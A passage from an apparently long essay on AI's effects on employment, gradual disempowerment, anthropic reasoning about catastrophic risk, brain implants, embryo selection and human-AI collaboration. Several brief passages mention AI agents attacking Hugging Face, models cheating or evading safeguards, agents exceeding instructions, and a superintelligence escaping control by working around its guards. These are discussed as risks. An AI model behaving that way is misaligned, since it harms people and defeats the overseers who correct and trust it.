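Two years later, graduates were still finding jobs at about the usual rate. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. AI could have reduced hiring in some occupations without raising graduate unemployment, because a graduate who can't become a programmer may take another job, as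 the operators' successors did.

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is a little less reassuring. Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find work. Goldman Sachs studied people who had lost jobs since 2025. Those it judged likely to have lost them to AI took about a month longer to find another and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be out of work a year later, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). The bank had to infer whether AI was the likely cause from each person's occupation, industry and whether the employer had abolished the post.

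Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American firms that use its products. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two firms had eliminated a job and dismissed someone because of automation, but two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors, many of them abroad, so American employment figures would not fully reflect the losses. The sample was not representative, but the firms' answers fit the payroll data.

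If this pattern continues, AI will mainly hurt people looking for their first job, whereas dial telephones hurt women who already had jobs. It could also lead to a shortage of experienced staff later. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026) describes hospitals where AI now does the simple medical coding (turning patient records into billing codes) that beginners used to learn on.

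### Why small effects don't settle the question

Suppose a bookkeeper must do ten one-hour tasks to finish a client's accounts. If AI can do nine of them, she can finish ten sets of accounts in the time one used to take, and her pay may rise if enough clients want the service. Once AI can also do the tenth, her pay falls to what it costs to run the AI.

Restrepo finds that wages can follow this path if computing is plentiful and the main obstacle is learning how to automate each task. Workers who do the last remaining task can earn a large premium, but they lose it when a machine can do that task too. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. So wages can fall suddenly at the end of automation even if employment figures were good while it was partial.

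They are also compatible with no fall at all. Someone who expects a calm period before a collapse can't treat the calm as evidence that the collapse is coming, and past technologies automated many tasks without automating all of them. Slow diffusion could also give people decades to adjust. A more informative measure would be who does the new tasks that AI creates. People currently seem to do most of the checking and integration. If AI agents took over that work as soon as it appeared, reinstatement would be failing.

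Under the four conditions, job losses from partial automation could still be transition costs. A lasting fall in the value of most people's work would not be a transition cost, but society could still compensate people for it, because total output would be higher than ever. In Restrepo's model, most income would go to the owners of computing power, and a government could tax them or make computing power public property. Whether the owners would have to agree depends on politics.

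### When nobody needs your work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. They think economies and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on human participation. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers, who can quit. If AI filled these roles more cheaply, those in charge would have less reason to care what people wanted.

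Each step could look sensible. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its rivals have, and a ministry does the same because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues consider the result an existential risk because people who lost all economic and political power might be unable to regain it.

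States that rely on oil revenue give the argument some support, since many of their rulers depend little on taxes from ordinary citizens and give those citizens little say in government. British history gives it less clear support. Workers gained the vote and legal unions in the nineteenth century, when employers needed their labor, but wages had begun to rise before most workers could vote.

One reply is that political power doesn't depend only on work. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because they vote. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work, pay taxes and serve in the police, and a government that ignored an election would need those people's cooperation. If AI did these jobs, votes would count only as long as whoever controlled the AI chose to respect them.

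A second reply is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If everyone had a capable assistant that reliably acted in their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. That would give them an advantage over workers in 1819, who could hardly meet without facing troops. The assistants would help less if a few companies ran them all, or if people understood the danger but had to keep up with their competitors.

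People could also own the machines. A citizen with a secure share in the income from AI would not need a wage, and owners usually have influence. But a share is secure only while courts and governments protect it. Norway is the best example of such protection, since its citizens still control its oil wealth through elected governments. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, which suggests that people should settle who owns the income from AI while employers and governments still need their work.

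## What past technologies show about catastrophic risk

Many past alarms about new technologies were correct, and our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Optimists use the history of technology to argue that AI is safe, as well as that it will create jobs. Andreessen, for example, says people also panicked about electric lighting, cars and radio. Optimists reason that earlier alarms were false and we survived, so the alarm about AI is false too.

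### Alarms that were wrong and alarms that were right

Some alarms about new technologies were groundless. In the 1890s, doctors warned that cycling would give people, especially women, a permanently strained "bicycle face". Eighteenth-century moralists feared that novels would corrupt young readers, and some Victorian doctors thought the shaking of trains could drive passengers insane. Nobody could explain well how these harms would happen, and millions of people soon cycled, read and travelled without suffering them.

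Other warnings were right, and governments took decades to act on them. Five workers died in 1924 at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive for petrol. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999.

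People have averted some disasters by heeding warnings. Nielsen (2024) recounts in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, gases that seemed safer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It helped that Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. In 2009, scientists led by a NASA researcher simulated a world without the agreement and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

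A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, and very little went wrong when the date changed. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason, because countries such as Italy, which had done much less, also had few problems.

A failed famine prediction supports the optimists better than the bicycle example does. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was an expert and gave a specific explanation of how it would happen, but he was badly wrong, largely because farmers adopted more productive crops. So an alarm can be wrong even when it has a plausible mechanism.

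How often alarms prove false depends on which ones are counted. People enjoy retelling the silly ones, but even Andreessen's list includes cars, which now kill over a million people a year. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for a mechanism and evidence. For AI, researchers have described a mechanism, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of its early steps. The alarm about AI differs from the fear of novels in this way, though it could still be wrong, as Ehrlich's was.

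### What survivors can learn from surviving

Many people survived the use of lead and asbestos and could count the victims. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so no one can find it in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record misleading about the worst disasters.

Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have nearly wiped out our ancestors about 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humans survive one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the 500 that had one. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor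 of 5.5.

People can never find in their own history an event that nobody could have survived. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of how likely such events are. A forum post, *we live in the luckiest timeline*, goes further and claims that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from surviving the Cold War or COVID-19.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our survival is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, because a long run without one is much more likely if they are. Suppose you seek out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. You learn little about the diet from their age, because you would have found some centenarians anyway. But if you had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet helps. On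 Thomas's view, our survival is more like the second case.

The same eruptions show why. Suppose the survivors' records cover eleven periods of a million years and contain one eruption. The probability of exactly one eruption is about 0.5% if the true chance is 50% per period, and about 39% if it is one in eleven. People had a 10% chance of surviving that eruption in either case, so their survival doesn't favour one rate over the other. The record therefore supports the lower rate by about 72 to 1, just as it would if eruptions were harmless.

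Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would have been alive to see it if the Earth had been destroyed. She has the same geological records as Jack, who lives on Earth, and it is hard to see why their estimates should differ. Ćirković and colleagues calculated how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. Estimating an unknown rate requires a different calculation.

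The dispute has affected the debate over whether particle accelerators could cause a disaster. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because more energetic cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues say this shouldn't reassure us if the disaster would have left no one to notice it. They prefer an estimate by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who use how late the Earth formed to calculate that such cosmic disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion years from the same model.

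Thomas has the better argument, although he admits that part of it depends on a disputed question about how to reason when the number of observers is uncertain. Burock (2025) also argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the problem isn't unique to observers and that established probability methods can handle it.

But this doesn't rescue the claim that we have survived new technologies and can therefore relax, because the record is much too short. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. Suppose that technology had brought a constant yearly risk of extinction throughout that time:

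| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 80 years | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Our survival so far is strong evidence against a catastrophic risk of 5% a year. But it favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one, and that difference matters greatly over a century. Superintelligence has no track record. Both sides agree that history is a poor guide to new dangers that humans create.

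### Two nuclear near misses

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and parts of the submarine were hotter than 45°C. In a 2005 study of Soviet accounts, the historian Svetlana Savranskaya reports one officer's recollection that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Another captain from the same mission doubted that B-59 had come so close to firing.

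On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained to the journalist David Hoffman that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles (*The Dead Hand*, 2009). The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov could not have fired anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, but he had only minutes to decide.

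The absence of nuclear war is not enough to tell us whether the safeguards were excellent or the world was lucky. Near misses help because they are more common than disasters, they leave witnesses, and investigators can see how many safeguards failed. For example, if a serious incident happened every two years on average, and one in fifty led to nuclear war, the yearly risk would be 1%. Historians can count the incidents once governments release the records, but they still have to estimate how many would have escalated.

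People can dispute that estimate. Petrov's decision may show that the system worked because a sensible man was in charge, or that it depended on who was on duty. But people who disagree about this can examine the procedures and ask what another officer would have done, which teaches them more than the fact that we are still here.

Nuclear war also might have left people alive to observe it. A comment on *we live in the luckiest timeline* objects that most people would have survived. Its estimate that at most a quarter of the population would have died may be too low, since a nuclear winter could have caused famine far from the fighting. But if anyone would have survived, the absence of nuclear war is fairly ordinary evidence about how likely it was. This applies even more clearly to COVID-19, which killed a small minority of the people it infected.

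### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We haven't drawn one yet, but we don't know what technologies are left to discover, and we can't undo a discovery.

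Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult and expensive to make, so only states have built them. Nobody knew beforehand that they would be so hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make one at home from ordinary materials. The few malicious people who worry Persson and Savulescu could then have destroyed cities.

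His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts. He doesn't claim that this is true. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so civilisation might recover from it. The preventive measures he considers include stronger global government and surveillance of nearly everyone, but a government with those powers could become a permanent tyranny.

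The urn also shows that a clean record is better evidence about the next draw than about many future draws. Suppose you treat every possible share of black balls as equally likely, then draw 100 balls without finding a black one. The chance that the next ball is black is only about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the next 100 is black is about 50%. If AI speeds up research, those 100 draws will come sooner. The comparison has an important limit, because inventors don't draw blindly and can often see a danger coming and build defences before it arrives.

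Nielsen, a physicist, worries about a kind of black ball he calls a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects that people will eventually discover some under present institutions, and that superintelligence will make this happen sooner.

He points out that confident reassurances have also been wrong. Admiral William Leahy, the American president's chief of staff during the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." His scepticism was understandable, because two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, do not look as though they could destroy a city. Foreseeing the danger required understanding physics that was only a few decades old.

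Critics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, but Nielsen sees three obstacles to giving one. Any route that people can already describe doesn't take a superintelligence to find. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who has worked out a practical route has good reason not to publish it. These obstacles explain why detailed scenarios are scarce, but they don't show that the danger is real, because they would apply equally to a danger that didn't exist. Nielsen admits that his view rests partly on a scientist's intuition about how much in nature remains undiscovered.

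Nielsen also gives the best historical evidence on the other side. Over the past four centuries, science has made individuals much more powerful, yet violence between people has generally fallen and life has become safer. Institutions, laws and habits of cooperation have so far more than kept up with that power. He calls himself an optimist because he thinks they could continue to, but only if people work as hard on safety as they do on making technology more powerful.

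### Does intelligence destroy its owners?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species using it, which he calls the "existential risk paradox". Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for billions, both without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and can already imagine several ways to cause its own extinction. Klotz concludes that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this problem, because any general ability to change the world can have consequences that its user failed to predict.

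Klotz's comparison of ages is unfair because horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are lineages of many species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Our own lineage has also lasted for billions of years. Klotz also chooses some of the longest-lived lineages on Earth, though most of the unintelligent species that ever existed are extinct. He acknowledges this survivorship bias and calls his argument "suggestive, not conclusive".

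His evidence from mass extinctions is no better. He notes that the animals that tended to survive them were small ones with flexible diets, not clever ones. But no animal at the time could have foreseen an asteroid impact or prevented it. Humans may be able to. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a technique that may one day protect other species as well as us.

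Cyanobacteria are an especially awkward example of a safe strategy, because they evidently transformed the world dangerously without any intelligence. Klotz credits them with filling the atmosphere with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life that existed then. Nielsen likens this event to "grey goo", the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines overrun the planet.

People lived for roughly 290,000 years before they took up farming, and built nuclear weapons about 10,000 years later. We therefore spent nearly all our history without a plausible means of destroying ourselves, so our long survival is weak evidence of whether we can handle having one. This history doesn't show that intelligence is bad on balance.

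### Learning from crashes

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air near Italy in early 1954. The Royal Navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Engineers put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights until the metal cracked. They found that the fuselage could fail from fatigue far sooner than its designers expected, and manufacturers everywhere used the result.

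The aviation industry has kept learning in this way. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, so that airlines can learn from near misses too. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worldwide risk of a passenger being killed on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022.

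Nielsen calls this a "safety loop" and argues that markets run it well when the danger is immediate and obvious to the customer, as when passengers avoid a type of aircraft that has just crashed. The loop works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Drivers who used leaded petrol noticed that their engines ran smoothly, but they didn't notice the slight harm to every child in the street. Laws and treaties eventually addressed the harm from lead and CFCs, but this took decades and was possible only because the damage built up slowly enough for people to respond.

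Some hazards are too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set off a reaction that burned up the whole atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, with a wide margin of safety. They ruled out the danger by understanding the physics, not by recalling that earlier alarms had been false.

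Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. People could correct that mistake because it didn't destroy the atmosphere. AI developers have no equivalent of the 1945 calculation because they can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its design.

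### Which past cases resemble AI

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone predicts a new one. Each choice for AI brings its own assumptions:

| Past cases | What someone assumes by comparing AI with them |
|---|---|
| Bicycles, novels, early trains | The feared harm has no real mechanism, and ordinary use will soon show this |
| Leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs | The harm is real but builds up slowly enough for people to prove it and act |
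| Aviation | Failures start small, and their lessons still apply to later designs |
| Nuclear weapons | One failure could be disastrous, but people can control the materials and learn from near misses |
| No close precedent | The first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it |

Technologies like the bicycle are the worst comparison for AI, because AI agents have already done damage that nobody asked for. Aviation is the best comparison for the systems companies have now, because people can study failures such as the Hugging Face attack and respond to them. Lead and asbestos show that an industry can resist good evidence for a long time.

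Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to the danger that someone will misuse very powerful AI. But a nuclear bomb is hard to make without rare materials, whereas anyone with suitable computers can copy a model once its files are public. Misuse of AI could therefore be harder to contain than nuclear weapons have been.

A superintelligence that escaped human control would have no close precedent. Optimists point out that people have survived earlier dangerous technologies, but those technologies, such as aircraft and bombs, couldn't look for ways around the people guarding them. This difference doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

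The comparison with aviation holds only if what engineers learn from weaker systems also applies to much stronger ones. Engineers could partly test this by predicting, before training each new model, how often it will cheat or evade its safeguards, and then checking. A long run of accurate predictions would be much better evidence of safety than the harmlessness of earlier technologies such as bicycles, but the next prediction could still fail for a system able to overpower its makers.

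## Whether augmentation can keep people safe and employed beside AI

Some technologists think people could keep up with superintelligence by becoming more capable themselves. Kurzweil expects us to merge with machines, and Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly to make that possible. If they are right, people who fear being left behind are wrong to assume that only the machines will improve.

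To keep people employed, augmentation would have to make a worker with AI worth more to an employer than AI alone. It would also have to help people understand what an AI is doing well enough to notice and correct its mistakes if it is to keep them safe. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a programmer whose AI tools triple her output may be well paid but have little idea how her own software works.

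### What a brain implant reads

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A brain-computer interface picks up these pulses through electrodes, and software turns them into commands. Most implants now in trials record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A paralysed person tries to move a hand, and the software learns which patterns of pulses go with which attempted movements. Neuralink's users start this way, but after a few minutes they think only about where the cursor should go, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements.

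Neuralink puts its implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Its competitor Synchron avoids open brain surgery by passing a mesh of electrodes up through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. But these electrodes are further from the neurons and pick up a coarser signal.

Very few people have these devices. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, Reuters reported, and more than 30 by late November. American regulators then allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The company has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

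Ten volunteers used Synchron's first implant to send messages, shop and bank online. The company stopped recruiting for trials of the second version because of a faulty connecting cable, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026). Paradromics implanted its first long-term device in June 2026. The patient can speak through a synthesised voice and make phone calls, according to Paradromics (2026), and researchers will follow her for six years. China is closest to ordinary medical use. Early in 2026 its regulator approved a system that restores some hand movement after spinal injuries, the first commercial approval anywhere, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026).

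Engineers measure the speed of an implant in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picks one of about a thousand options every second transmits 10 bits per second. In 2017, three people with implants in a Stanford University study reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. By Neuralink's own figures, several of its participants have reached 8 to 10, the range of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week. The company also reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in *Nature Neuroscience* in which two paralysed people typed at up to 22 words a minute by trying to move their fingers.

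Brain implants are a great gain for patients. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, says on the company's *Clinical Trials* page that it helped him find work. But the implant restores an ability most people already have, and every human trial listed on that page is for people with paralysis, speech loss or severe vision impairment. Nobody has yet shown that an implant would make a healthy worker better at their job.

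### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk's case for giving implants to healthy people is that we communicate too slowly. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that for an AI able to communicate at terabits per second, a conversation with us would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped that in perhaps five years implants would reach a megabit per second, about 100,000 times the rate Neuralink now reports.

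The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the brain itself is the slow part. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while our senses take in about a billion. The larger number comes mainly from the eye. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, each of the 6 million colour-sensing cells in one eye produces about 270 bits per second, which makes 1.6 billion in all.

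The smaller number measures only the choices that affect the outcome of a task. A fast typist writing 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for very different activities, including memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. Most were between 5 and 20 bits per second, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. Meister concludes that someone with Musk's implant could communicate with a computer no faster than by telephone.

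Neuralink's data rate depends a good deal on how it is counted. Counted the way a typist's is, its 40 words a minute is only about 3 bits per second, although the company reports 10 for moving a cursor. Cursor tests treat every target as equally likely, while the next letter of a word is often easy to guess and so carries less information.

Other researchers think 10 bits per second is too low or doesn't apply to everything the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages. It also cites the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. An implant could therefore carry much more information if it controlled a robotic body. But supervising an AI is deliberate thought, so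 the objection doesn't help Musk's argument much.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that behaviour carries only tens of bits per second but still wants faster implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate has only a few characters. He adds that people want to feel they are moving and seeing for themselves, so someone who has lost the use of her arms may not be satisfied with telling a robot to pour her a beer.

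His company's *Think Fast* claims a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its device. The company measured this by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from their brain activity. That is a good test of the electrodes, but it doesn't show how fast a person could use the device to express what they choose to say.

The same distinction limits how much better electrodes could speed up a person. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word can be active in your brain while you are still deciding whether to say it. An implant that sent every such word would be faster, but it would send words you didn't mean to say. If it waited for you to confirm each one, it would be only as fast as your decisions. Jiang allows that implants could still bring real gains by predicting words and correcting errors. Scientists have only measured people using their natural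 bodies, so a faster, undiscovered stream of thought might exist. On present evidence, though, an implant might make a healthy person a few times faster than a computer mouse does, which is far short of a megabit.

Musk's idea of merging with AI has a more serious problem than speed, because a faster connection would tell an AI what you want sooner but wouldn't give it a reason to do it. He notes that the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much cleverer than the older parts that produce hunger and desire, yet works mostly to satisfy them. He suggests that AI could become a further layer that serves human wishes in the same way. But the cortex and the rest of the brain evolved together in one body and die with it, while an AI in a data centre doesn't depend on your survival. People would have to solve the alignment problem first, and giving an unaligned system a two-way link to the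 brain would be dangerous.

### How much embryo selection can do

Parents undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of each embryo from a few cells and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to make a polygenic score, which is a prediction of a trait such as height or intelligence. If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, its expected advantage over the average embryo is roughly:

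gain in IQ points ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here i(n) is how far the best of n embryos is likely to be above the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the embryos are siblings, and siblings show only about half of the genetic variation found in a population.

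With ten embryos and an R² of 5%, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.6 points. Doubling R² to 10% raises it to 5.2 points. Extra embryos help less and less:

| Embryos | Gain if R² = 5% | Gain if R² = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points |

Real gains would be smaller, partly because many embryos never lead to a birth. If each of the ten has a 50% chance, parents will often have to use their second or third choice, and the gain falls from 5.2 points to about 3.8. Scores also tend to predict less well between siblings than between strangers, because they partly reflect differences in how families raise their children.

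Published estimates vary mostly because they assume different values of R². In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add 11.5 IQ points. The formula gives that answer only if the score predicts half the variation in IQ, which no existing score comes close to doing. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the scores then available. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

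Companies have claimed larger gains. In 2024, *The Guardian* reported that managers at Heliospect Genomics had told an undercover reporter that their method could add more than six IQ points, and that testing 100 embryos would cost up to $50,000. To gain six points by selecting from ten embryos, the predictor would have to explain about 13.5% of the variance in IQ between siblings, before any allowance for failed pregnancies. That isn't impossible, but outside researchers should test the claim on siblings who have already taken IQ tests.

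A gain of a few IQ points could matter more to a society than to a child. Raising everyone's IQ by five points would nearly triple the share of people above 145, from about 0.13% to 0.38%, and some of them might become outstanding scientists. But this would require almost all parents to use IVF. If only 1% did, the number of people above 145 would rise by less than 2%. Neither result would help adults who are already worried about their jobs.

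### Editing genes instead of choosing them

Selection can only pick from the combinations of genes that the parents produce. Germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change, could in principle go much further. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

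Intelligence is much harder to edit for than resistance to a single virus. A 2018 study of 1.1 million people found 1,271 genetic variants associated with how long they stayed in education, and a typical variant was associated with less than two weeks of extra schooling. A large effect would therefore require hundreds of edits, and researchers don't know for certain which variants cause the difference and which merely sit near one that does. Even a single edit can do damage. In experiments published in 2020, Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University cut one gene in human embryos and found that many of the cells lost large parts of the chromosome carrying it, or the whole chromosome.

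Investors have nevertheless become interested in embryo editing. In 2025, a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether the practice could be safe. Its backers include Altman, and it says its aim is to prevent disease. The same year, three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium on using heritable editing to create children. American law already prevents regulators from considering trials of such editing.

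### Working with AI

The third kind of augmentation, relying closely on AI tools, is the only one that most people can use now. It already lets people write, program and analyse data in ways they couldn't alone. In a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This is impressive evidence of augmentation, but a manager could see it as a reason to employ one person instead of two.

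A worker's position is more secure if she adds something that the AI lacks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. In one experiment, people identified bird species correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

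The people in the bird experiment knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. Those judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so when they overruled the AI, they usually made the result worse. Across all the experiments, combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern continues, people will add less to many tasks as AI improves.

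The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used much weaker systems than today's. They also mostly tested single decisions, whereas a real job includes working out what needs deciding. The combinations did better at creating text, images and other content than at making decisions. Still, Ethan Goh and colleagues found the same problem in medicine in a 2024 trial of GPT-4, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Access to the model hardly improved the doctors' scores, but the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. Better training might close part of that gap, since many of the doctors had little experience with such models.

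### What happens when the tool is switched off

Relying on AI can also make people worse at the work they are supposed to be checking. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

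The most likely explanation is that the doctors had got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. The study doesn't prove this, because the researchers did not assign patients at random and the clinics became busier. Three months is also a short time, and the doctors might have recovered their skill with practice.

The loss of skill matters even while the AI stays on, because an AI can miss a growth, and a doctor who has stopped looking carefully won't find it either. Likewise, people who have stopped checking an AI agent carefully won't notice when it cheats or exceeds its instructions. Nobody worries much that accountants have become slower at long division, because a calculator almost never gets the answer wrong.

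People who are still learning may be more vulnerable. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld the answers improved practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores. In a smaller trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. AI users who asked for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

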